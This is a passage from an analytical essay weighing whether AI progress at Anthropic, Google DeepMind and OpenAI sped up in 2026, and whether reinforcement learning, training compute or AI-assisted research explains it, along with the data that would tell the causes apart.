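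The public data can't refute this objection, but two points count against it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but gained 10 points on Anthropic's index within about eight months. Anthropic was therefore already gaining from reinforcement learning before late 2025, and only a much larger use of it could have been new then. The objection also can't explain a faster fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss in 2026, because that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The second point depends on METR's rather tentative reading of the curve.

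If the speed-up was a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress would continue in a straight line at the new rate, or slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share may already be too high to double again. If AI help is the cause, progress should speed up further as the models improve.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also uses AI heavily, but Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

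In an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the recent gains. This may be compatible with the October report, since AI help could be large and still only keep progress on its old trend as ideas get harder to find. But the report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while he was speaking generally. If AI help speeds up research wherever laboratories use it, Google DeepMind should have seen a larger effect.

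Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much AI contributes to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with the lengths of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks, and a model can improve quickly on those while adding much less to the messier work of research.

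### The figures that would separate the causes

The most useful missing figure is the training compute of each model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Larger runs would explain the break if the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, while software would explain it if they lay well below that curve. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies already know these numbers and could publish them right away. The companies would need to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, because only pretraining affects the loss.

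Even that graph would not show how much of a software gain depends on the size of the run. Davidson's downscaled test would show this by training a small model with the new algorithms. OpenAI could also settle most of the doubts about measurement without new training by running its old base models on a larger and more varied set of text and correcting for tokenizers as Ivanov did.

Separating AI's contribution to software from people's is harder. The dates of the discoveries that went into Spud would help, because research from 2024 can't owe much to the agents of 2026. Records of staff numbers, experiment compute and AI use at each laboratory would also help. dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that its heaviest users, at the 90th percentile, doubled their spending on tokens between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each. If AI help drives progress, increases that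 large should affect the pace some months later, and they are easier to distinguish from steady growth in chips. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to measure how much AI speeds up its research and to share data with OpenAI and others. But a company's estimate of its own speed-up will be hard to check while the underlying evidence stays redacted.
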